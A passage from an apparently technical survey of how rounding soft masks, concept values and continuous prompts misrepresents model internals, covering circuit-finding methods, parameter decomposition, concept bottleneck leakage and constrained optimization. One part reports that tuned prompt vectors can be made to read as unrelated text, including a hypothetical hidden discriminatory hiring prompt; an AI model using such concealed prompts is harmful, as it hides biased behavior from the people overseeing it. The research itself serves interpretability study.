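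In their experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues average all the mask values and search for the threshold that keeps that share of the masks, rather than fixing the threshold at 0.5. It usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. With masks of 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, so this method keeps three edges and removes the one at 0.4. With masks of 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, so it keeps two edges, including the one at 0.4, whose mask is raised to 1. Whether an edge appears in the circuit can therefore depend on the masks of unrelated edges.

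A second set of masks, one for each component, adds another mismatch. (Without these masks, it was hard to remove enough edges during the search.) During training, the strength of an edge is its own mask times the mask of the component it comes from. If both masks are 0.6, the edge has a strength of 0.36, but rounding each mask at one half would set its strength to 1.

### What survives rounding

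The published scores compare the rounded circuit with the full model on prompts that the search did not use. The scores therefore reflect any damage from rounding, but don't show how large it was.

One test uses sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the model should continue with the other name mentioned earlier. With 200 examples and about 96.6% of edges removed, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC, which tests the removal of one edge at a time, and 3.47 for a method that estimates every edge's importance from gradients. Only the Edge Pruning circuit did better than choosing between the two names at random, which would score about 0.69.

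Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two transformers whose true circuits were known, because a compiler called Tracr had produced their weights from written programs. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly, one for a program that reverses a list and one for a program that computes the share of x's seen so far. This is good evidence that a mask search can find a real mechanism. But these transformers have only two or three layers, and a compiled model probably has fewer of the backup parts that make trained models hard to describe. The list-reversing program also needed some adjustment of the training settings, because it was easy to remove too many edges or too few, and an ordinary model has no known circuit to check the result against.

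The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True". With written instructions, a circuit of 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges got 79.25% of answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. The two gave the same answer 90% of the time, but with those accuracies they could have agreed up to 97.25% of the time. The small drop in accuracy therefore understates how often they disagreed.

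The circuits with good scores are also usually too large to draw. Bhaskar and colleagues print a diagram of a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" with 99.79% of the edges removed. It gets 55% of answers right and agrees with the model on 64% of prompts. They say that denser circuits do better but would be unwieldy to plot. The diagram is therefore a much worse description of the model than the circuits behind the main results.

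Bhaskar and colleagues also measured the effect of removing each of the circuit's edges from the circuit and, separately, from the full model. Edges that mattered in the model always mattered in the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups that the search had removed from the circuit. They advise checking any insight from a circuit on the full model, which seems wise.

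### Masks that are hard during training

Hard masks in the forward pass avoid the problem of the edge at 0.4. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) uses them in DiscoGP, which masks individual weights as well as edges. Each training step adds noise to every mask, rounds the result to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, and uses the straight-through estimator for the gradients. No connection is ever partly on, but because the masks are random samples, a mask that has not settled near 0 or 1 by the end of training can differ between training and the final circuit.

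DiscoGP's loss has three terms, which reward a circuit for giving the full model's answer, for being small, and for leaving the model able only to guess when the circuit is removed. Yu and colleagues call the third term completeness. They report that DiscoGP's circuits do nearly perfectly on their own and that removing them reduces the model to guessing. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss directly rewards that outcome.

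Researchers also disagree about how to switch off the rest of the model. DiscoGP sets the removed parts to zero. Other researchers had found circuits by replacing those parts with signals from altered prompts, and when Yu and colleagues tested these circuits with zeros instead, performance fell to nearly random. They argue that an altered prompt still carries much of the original information, so those circuits were never working alone. The usual objection to zeros is that they put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Both points have some force, and a claim that a circuit "works on its own" means little unless readers know what replaced the rest of the model.

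Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model as well as the search. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then searched for circuits made of nodes, which are single neurons or channels. Each node has a trainable number, which a step function turns into a mask of 0 or 1. If the mask is 0, the search removes the node by freezing it at its average activity.

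Even with hard masks, the circuit people read differs somewhat from the one at the last training step. After training, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just meets a target loss, and the result is sometimes far from the number at the end of training. The pruned models also tend to be over- or underconfident, so the researchers fit a scale and a shift to the final scores. They report the loss with this correction applied, and say it's unclear whether the correction is principled in general.

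Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

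Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient by freezing everything else, and whether they were necessary by removing only the circuit from the full model. The circuits passed the first test, and removing them made the model's performance severely worse.

The paper's most convincing evidence is a successful prediction about the full model. One task is to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, with two. In the circuit, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text grows, from 0.1 for two open brackets in 20 tokens to 0.02 for two in 100. So the full model should close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did, without any pruning. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets,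 as the circuit implied.

Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. That could mean they use the same mechanism, or just that long lists are hard. The mistakes also closely followed the strength of the averaged signal, which links the failure to the circuit more directly.

The researchers don't call the circuits fully faithful. Part of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces supposedly irrelevant activity with values from other inputs instead of an average, and even this part was much harder to pass in early experiments. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

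### Can a mask search create the behavior it finds?

Suppose two parts of a model react to a male name. One adds 4 to the score for a certain word and the other subtracts 4, so their effects cancel in the full model. If a search removes only the second part, the remaining circuit strongly favors the word, so it behaves differently from the model even though all its parts come from the model.

A search has many chances to find such combinations, since there are more than 10^57 ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000. The concern has a history in image recognition, where Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) looked for useful subnetworks inside networks with random weights. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, notes that masks alone can give such networks good performance on vision tasks. The search can't have discovered a skill the networks had learned, because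 their weights were never trained.

Drori repeated much of the OpenAI work on small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense version of one task. The normal task was to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or with "she" if the name was female. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit that did this with more than 95% accuracy.

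The nonsense circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the normal task. This difference suggests that the model's training made the real behavior easier to find. But since a nonsense task can also yield a 30-node circuit with a low loss, finding one doesn't prove anything about this model. Researchers who report a circuit's size could also report the size for a nonsense task as a control.

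Circuits for sensible tasks would also have misled a reader about what two parts of the original model did. In the original model, one attention head attended back to the name. The pruned version of the head attended equally to every word, and still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names. Another node classified questions in the circuit but not in the original model.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The pronoun should match the first name, but the two names had opposite genders in every sentence used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On new sentences with two names of the same gender, many of the 77 circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of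 the time. The search had often found circuits that used a shortcut the model evidently didn't use.

Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits. So these results don't show that the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. Normalization may also have let the pruned models score well without working as the original models do. Transformers rescale their activations before the final prediction, so when pruning shrinks the total, the rescaling amplifies any small signal that remains. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It improved the results on same-gender sentences for one model but worsened them for another, so it isn't a full solution.

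### Many circuits for one behavior

Even a circuit that matches the model perfectly may be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One of them, an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR without error on their own. They then counted the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with the neurons' activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

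Larger networks had more explanations, although training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the options to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is a good rule anyway, since a true explanation could have one more node than a false one.

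Edge Pruning shows a milder version of this in GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search from 12 random starting points for each of three tasks. The circuits for each task were about the same size and matched the model about equally well, but they did not contain all the same edges. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either, was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of the same size share three quarters of their edges. The shared edges are a safer basis for a description than edges found in only one run.

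Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits in language models with around 1 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming a film's main character and then that character's enemy. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons by measuring and estimating their effects, without learned masks, and replaced their activity with their activity on the first step alone. In most cases the model then preferred the answer to the first step, for example Simba instead of Scar. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

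With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. For the Lion King question, between 4 and 8 neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the model. For some of the questions where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. A list of all 12 neurons can therefore wrongly suggest a single mechanism that needs every one of them.

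Another experiment in the same paper shows that random neurons are a weak control. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons therefore seemed to matter for the question, but giving them the values they had on other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on, with no sign that it removed information about the particular city.

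Replacing signals with ones from other prompts can also hide missing parts of a circuit. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a search that swaps signals within pairs can leave out the parts that copy the name. Gao and colleagues found that such circuits scored well but were incomplete. Since each kind of replacement misses something, a circuit that performs well under several kinds is more credible than one that performs well only under the kind used in its search.

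Having several valid circuits isn't always a problem, since, as Méloux and colleagues point out, someone who wants only to predict or steer a model may be content with any explanation that works. But having several does limit what a circuit can show about the model. The edges in each of the 85 circuits can be enough to produce the behavior, but the circuits can't all be right about how the model computes XOR if they describe incompatible mechanisms. This matters for safety because someone who disables one circuit may leave another that does the same job.

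### Requiring that removed parts can return

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggested fixing this by removing random or deliberately harmful selections of what lies outside the circuit, instead of removing all of it at once. In the example with the two opposing parts, the search kept the part that adds 4 and removed the one that subtracts 4. If the removed part can return at any strength, the score can fall back to 0, so that part no longer counts as unneeded.

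Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built this idea into a method known as SPD. It divides each of a model's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. For every input x, a small trained network gives each piece a causal importance g(x) between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random mask

m = g(x) + (1 − g(x)) · r,

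where r is a new random number between 0 and 1. Training requires the masked model to give the same output as the original. One penalty keeps the importances low, and another keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

The importance g is therefore a lower limit for the mask. A piece with g = 1 always stays on. A piece with g = 0 can have any mask value from 0 to 1, and the output should not change. A piece with g = 0.4 gets masks between 0.4 and 1, so training covers rounding it up to 1 but not down to 0. In Edge Pruning, by contrast, a mask that has settled at 0 is 0 in nearly every draw, so the search almost never covers what happens when the edge comes back.

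SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models. Its weakness is that random masks rarely produce the worst case. For example, a model might have 100 pairs of unneeded pieces, where one piece in each pair adds 1 to a score and the other subtracts 1. Removing all of them leaves the score unchanged. Removing only the pieces that subtract raises it by 100, but random masks typically move it by about 4 because the pairs' effects partly cancel.

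The successor, VPD, adds this kind of worst case to training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use gradient ascent to find the masks within the permitted ranges that do the most damage, then train the pieces to withstand them. They show why this matters with an absurd decomposition, a lookup table with a separate piece for every training example that gives the right output on that example alone. It reproduces the model perfectly if all the other pieces are off, but fails once they can come back on and interfere. Withstanding these masks also means that the pieces needed for one input don't disturb another, so explanations of single inputs should combine into explanations of many.

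### VPD on a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use across the 24 matrices they decomposed, and an average of 205 were important for each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks. The last column shows how much of the original training would produce an equally good model.

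| Masks | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Rounded: on if importance is above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Rounded: on if importance is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Soft: importance used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Rounded: on if importance is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

This comparison separates the error in the soft masks from the effect of rounding them. Rounding lowers the loss by 0.05 with a threshold of 0 and raises it by 0.03 with a threshold of 0.5. Both changes are small next to the 0.28 difference in loss between the soft masks and the original model, so most of the error here comes from how the soft masks describe the model rather than from rounding.

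With the best rounded masks, the typical probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower than in the original model, which is a large enough error to matter. Random masks do better than rounded ones, probably because they leave the supposedly unneeded pieces about half on instead of removing them all. Together, these pieces evidently contribute to the model's predictions.

Searching for harmful masks reveals much more. These masks can change only the pieces to which VPD assigns less than full importance, and the table shows how far the predictions move from the original model's as the search gets longer.

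| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text still makes some sense. After 160, its predictions are almost unrelated to the original model's. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore change the output almost completely, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

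Perfect robustness may be the wrong target, though. Unused parts of a network produce a little random noise, and a long enough search over removals can combine that noise to break even a correct description. VPD limits this by using one pattern of removals for a whole batch of inputs, so the search can't tailor the noise to each input. How much robustness is enough is still an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring the description to hold for the removals and edits someone would realistically make.

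They made one such edit, changing a single piece to alter the model's predictions of emoticons. This is a direct test, because the pieces are parts of the model's own weights. But most of the model remains unexplained. The importances show which pieces a prediction needs, but how those pieces interact in the network's nonlinear steps is largely left to future work. The model is also tiny compared with the ones people use.

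Bushnaq and colleagues think circuits found with learned masks in earlier work are very unlikely to survive harmful partial removals, because those searches used the masks as the removals. This is only a prediction, but anyone with a published circuit could test it by keeping the circuit fixed, using gradient ascent to switch the removed edges partly back on, and measuring how quickly the circuit's answers change.

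## What do discrete labels leave out when the model keeps using soft values?

The masks in the previous section usually became 0 or 1 before anyone read the circuit. Some other models keep using soft values after training, and only the labels that people read are rounded. A screen might show "red plumage: yes" while the model calculates with 0.6. Because the label leaves out the exact value, two inputs with identical labels can lead to different answers.

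### Soft and hard concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. A concept predictor assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each concept on a named list, and a label predictor, often a weighted sum, computes the answer from those values alone. Koh and colleagues described the best-known version in 2020. In a common test, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are features such as red plumage or a pointed beak, and the answer is the species. A person can see which features led to the answer and correct any that the model got wrong.

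Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) distinguish soft models from hard ones in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A soft model passes the concept probabilities to the label predictor. A hard model first rounds each probability to 0 or 1, so the label people read is also the value the model uses.

There are three common ways to train the two stages. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of a trained concept predictor. Joint training adjusts both stages at once, so the loss on the final answer also affects the concept values.

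### When 0.6 and 0.9 both read as "yes"

Leakage is the information about the answer that the soft concept values carry beyond the hard labels:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the answer, ĉ the soft values and c the hard labels. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the answer given only the hard labels, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the soft values as well.

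Suppose a model has to tell cardinals from tanagers in 100 photographs, and its only concept is red plumage. All the birds are red, so every value rounds to "yes".

| Soft value | Label | Cardinals | Tanagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 45 | 5 |
| 0.6 | yes | 5 | 45 |

Someone who sees only "yes" has to guess the species, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Within each row, 90% of the birds belong to one species, which leaves about 0.47 bits, so the leakage is about 0.53 bits. A soft model can get 90 of the 100 birds right by answering "cardinal" for 0.9 and "tanager" for 0.6, while a hard model gets 50. The soft model's explanation for each answer would still be that the bird has red plumage.

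Papers define c differently. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use the hard representation, which is the model's own rounded label, so the formula measures what a reader of that label misses. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the true concept labels, so the formula measures whether the soft values carry information beyond the named concept. The two versions agree in the bird example because every rounded label is correct.

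### Accurate answers from uninformative concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a case where the concepts should have been useless. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was "no" on every image. They trained the concept predictor first, without reference to the task, and then trained a label predictor on its probabilities. The label predictor was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

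The probabilities were informative because they depended on how far each image was from the predictor's boundary between "four" and "not four". An image's position relative to that boundary reflects its general shape. The "four" value correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and position along that direction alone distinguished odd from even 86% of the time.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) compared soft and hard concept bottleneck models in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

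| Data | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, concept unrelated to the answer | 85.6 | 49.5 |
| Artificial points, concept never present | 98.1 | 47.4 |
| Odd or even digits, the two concept digits removed | 67.3 | 50.5 |
| Odd or even digits, all digits present | 64.2 | 59.6 |

In the last row, the concepts identify two of the ten digits, one odd and one even. A model using only that information would have to guess whether each of the other eight is odd or even, so its accuracy should be about 60%. The hard model almost matches that figure, and the soft model exceeds it.

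A newer version of the test shuffles the concept labels before training, so that they are unrelated to the images. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a hard model trained this way scored at or near chance on two sets of photographs. LF-CBM, whose label predictor uses continuous concept activations, was almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its concept names evidently had little to do with how it reached its answers.

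Joint training can also cause the values for named concepts to carry information about a missing one. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive, but gave the model concepts for only the first two. Those concepts determine the answer when they agree, but the model can only guess when they disagree, so they allow an accuracy of 75%. The jointly trained soft model got more than 90% because its value for each named concept also carried information about the third number.

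### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(y; ĉ | c) by training two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that also uses the soft values. The estimated leakage is the difference between their average logarithmic losses. On artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell as the real leakage fell. How steadily it fell depended on the type of classifier, and some estimates were negative, although real leakage cannot be. An imperfect classifier's loss overstates the entropy, so the difference can err in either direction.

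Another measure from 2025, concept-to-label leakage (CTL), treats each concept separately. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for these models, calculate it as

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)

and average it over the concepts. It compares two amounts of information without checking that they are the same information. If the true concept and the predicted value each carry 0.3 bits about the answer, but about different aspects of it, CTL is zero even though the value leaks. It can also miss information that only appears when the label predictor combines several concepts.

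A low CTL score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, about 0.1 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept values, though clean, don't explain its answer.

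Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure the leakage and locate it. They train a decision tree on the true hard concepts, then check whether the probabilities of the concepts already used on a path can further split the examples at its end. For the birds, the hard tree would stop at "red plumage: yes" with 50 cardinals and 50 tanagers. Splitting this group again at a red-plumage probability of 0.75 would separate most of the cardinals from most of the tanagers. The leakage is the resulting reduction in uncertainty, 0.53 bits. The finished tree includes the extra split, so it shows which cases depend on a probability and where the cutoff is.

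### Can hard labels leak?

Makonnen and colleagues, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, say that hard concepts also leak, although less than soft ones. The evidence is an experiment in which the task was again to tell odd digits from even ones. The concepts were meaningless, and each recorded which side of a random boundary an image fell on.

| Number of random concepts | Hard accuracy (%) | Soft accuracy (%) |
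|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A long list of yes-or-no labels can thus describe an image quite well even if none of them means anything to a person, which is a good reason to distrust high accuracy as evidence that the concepts are sensible. But this isn't leakage as the formula defines it, because the information is all in the hard labels, where a reader could see it.

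Hard labels can leak in the stricter sense if they are systematically wrong. Suppose the concept predictor rounds to "no" for 20 of the 50 tanagers, although all of them are red. Each "no" now identifies a tanager, so a label predictor that has learned this gets 70 of the 100 birds right. The reader sees the value that the model uses, but the model uses "not red" to mean "tanager". The leakage is about 0.24 bits relative to the true concepts and zero relative to the model's own rounded labels.

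Whether a hard model can exploit such errors depends on how it is trained. With independent training, the label predictor learns only from true concept labels, so it does not learn the code. Sequential training on rounded predictions would let it learn the code, and joint training could reward the concept predictor for making more of these errors. The hard models of Lockhart and colleagues stayed close to chance when the concepts were uninformative, so this kind of leakage was not a problem there. Alshami and colleagues found that soft concepts leak more than hard ones and that aiming for higher concept accuracy can reduce leakage.

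### Corrections that make the answer worse

Leakage can make a model less accurate when somebody corrects its concepts. Suppose the soft bird model correctly answers "tanager" because the value for red plumage is 0.6. A person checks the photograph, confirms that the bird is red and sets the value to 1. The model then wrongly answers "cardinal", because in training the higher value usually went with cardinals. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar result for LF-CBM. Replacing all its concept values with the true ones sharply lowered its accuracy, while the same change helped the hard model.

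Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is harmless and often necessary, because real lists of concepts rarely contain everything that the answer depends on. One experiment used only 22 concepts for the bird photographs. An independently trained model got 47.6% of the species right. A model with 500 additional unnamed values got 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. Its training included an extra loss for wrong answers after all the concepts had been set to their true values, and correcting its concepts improved its answers. (The 47.6% model was also soft, so the difference isn't the cost of rounding.)

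Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two separately trained copies of the simpler model did. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way. But after several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the simpler model with every concept corrected, so it must have been using information from outside the 22 concepts. The five largest weights alone leave out much of what made it accurate.

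The paper proposes two conditions for harmless leakage. The extra values should hold all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information in each concept should be in the value that a person would correct. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that these conditions alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because the label predictor also matters. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that even with an optimal label predictor, there are cases that come as close as desired to meeting both conditions but where correcting a concept raises the expected squared error by any chosen amount.

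They also tested correcting only some of the concepts, as a busy person would. The extra loss in Espinosa Zarlenga's method reduced the harm from correcting every concept but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting a few. Adding a penalty for every correction that raised the loss greatly reduced this problem.

### Prompts that read as a different task

The same mismatch can occur with whole sentences. A language model converts each word of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. In prompt tuning, gradient descent adjusts these vectors while the model's weights stay frozen, so the continuous prompt it produces need not correspond to any words. The obvious way to read this prompt is to replace each vector with the closest word in the model's vocabulary, which is another use of argmax.

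Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading that reading can be. They trained prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and tried to make each prompt read as an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. The training loss was

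loss on the task + 0.01 × squared distance from the vectors of the unrelated text,

with the distance averaged over the words. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the second term.

| Task | Unconstrained accuracy (%) | Accuracy near unrelated text (%) | Word overlap with that text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film review on a five-point scale | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
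| News topic | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

With one prompt, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but the prompt read, word for word, as an instruction to combine two facts and write down what follows from them. With another, it graded film reviews, but the prompt read as a line of computer code. Accuracy fell by about as much when the target texts were accurate descriptions of the tasks as when they were unrelated, roughly 1.5% on average. So a prompt that reads as the right instruction is no better evidence of what its vectors do than one that reads as unrelated text.

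The mismatch arises much as it does in the bird example, where 0.6 and 0.9 both round to "yes". Infinitely many vectors have the same closest word, and a deep network can respond very differently to two of them. A concept value can carry extra information in only one number, whereas GPT-2 Large uses 1,280 numbers for each word. Longer prompts and larger models made the mismatch easier to produce. With four-word prompts, the overlap stayed below 60%. Accuracy on the film reviews fell by 1.2% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Even the largest model is small by current standards, so these results don't show whether the trend continues in today's models.

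Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so their results show that such prompts exist and are easy to find, not that ordinary training produces them. An attentive reader might notice clues in the imperfect matches. In one film-review prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy was slightly higher than with the exact text. But someone malicious could choose a perfect match. Khashabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose prompt for ranking job applications reads as a harmless instruction but discriminates against a minority.

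### What rounding before use costs

When the model calculates with the hard labels, people read the same values that the model uses, but the model loses any accuracy that depended on the soft values. Alshami and colleagues report that hard models often do worse on the task and are harder to optimize.

Some of that lost accuracy comes from discarding real uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two answers, so a value near one half was a strong clue to that answer. The soft model got 99.7% right and the hard model 51.9%. The leakage formula would count this clue as leakage, although a reader might be happy for the model to use it if the label could also be "unsure".

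To solve this, they ran the concept predictor repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each result, and used the share of runs that gave "yes". Accuracy rose to 95.2% on that dataset and stayed near chance on the datasets with uninformative concepts. When the concept was only slightly ambiguous, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 99.5% for the soft model. Averaging the probabilities without rounding them first brought the leakage back. But the share is still a soft value, so people would have to see it and not just "yes".

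Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap between soft and hard accuracy as a warning that the list of concepts is inadequate. Experts could then look for the missing concept and add it, which might recover some of the accuracy in a readable form. This seems a better first response than accepting the soft model's explanations.

For prompts, rounding before use means giving the model the nearest words instead of the vectors. The news classifier would then receive an instruction about combining two facts, so rounding after training is unlikely to preserve its performance. Khashabi and colleagues warn that adding a readability term to the continuous search doesn't solve this, because a prompt can score well on the task and read fluently while its words describe something else. A safer search would score the words themselves, as hard straight-through training does with logic gates.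 Even then, the words might make no sense to a person, as happened with the working prompts made of real words that Shin and colleagues found in 2020.

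## Do properties other than accuracy survive rounding?

Training often enforces properties other than accuracy. A relaxed model may have to stay within a budget, avoid loops in a graph, give stable answers when its input changes slightly, or forget something it learned. An accuracy score doesn't measure these properties directly, so rounding can violate one of them while leaving the score almost unchanged.

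### A budget that rounding breaks

Suppose a relaxed model chooses among eight items and the budget allows five. If it gives every item a weight of 0.6, the total is 4.8, within the budget. Rounding at a threshold of one half turns every weight into 1, so the selection contains all eight items.

Di Vito, Guven and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Graph Diffusion for Mixed-Integer Optimization*, give a condition under which a threshold is safe. Write the constraint as h(u) ≤ 0, where u is the list of weights. The slack, s = −h(u), is the room left before the constraint breaks, and δ is the distance that rounding moves the weights. If h can't change faster than a rate L, the rounded selection meets the constraint whenever

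L × δ ≤ s.

The Lipschitz bound from the section on guarantees applies to constraints as well as losses. For the budget, the constraint function h is the sum of the weights minus 5. If δ is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, L is 1.

| Weights | Total | Slack | Distance moved | Rounded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Four at 0.95, four at 0.05 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4 |
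| Five at 0.95, three at 0.05 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 |

The condition guarantees that the selection in the middle row meets the budget, but it doesn't guarantee this for the others. The selection in the last row also meets the budget because some weights move up while others move down, which the condition doesn't account for.

Optimization tends to use up any slack in the budget. If a method corrects an over-budget solution by moving it to the nearest permitted point, that point lies exactly on the limit. With a budget of five, keeping the five largest weights would always meet the limit, but if eight weights were all 0.6, the choice of five would be arbitrary.

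Getting most of the individual choices right doesn't ensure that the constraint holds. Di Vito and colleagues tested several methods on power grids, where the task is to choose which lines to switch on, and a few wrong choices can cut an area off from every generator. In the 500-node grid, a simple neural network agreed with the reference solution on 92.5% of the lines, yet all 1,000 of its configurations failed to allow a workable flow of power. Another method agreed on 89.6% of the lines, but 21% of its configurations failed.

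In a test of choosing among 150 financial assets, the network closest to the reference choices matched 88% of them but often broke a limit on which assets could be combined. Its final portfolios were 13.5% worse than the best possible. The paper's own method matched only 84% of the choices, but it never broke the limit, and its portfolios were 6.6% worse than the best. Because that method corrects the soft choices at every step and makes repairs after the threshold, this result doesn't show that a threshold alone would keep portfolios within the limit.

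### Removing the last loops from a causal graph

For graphs of cause and effect, a threshold can help to satisfy the constraint. No chain of arrows in such a graph may lead back to its start, since a variable would then cause itself. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned this yes-or-no rule into a smooth function that gradient-based methods can use. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, meaning one with arrows and no loops, and their method is known as NOTEARS.) If W is a matrix that records how strongly each of d variables affects each of the others, the function is

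h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d.

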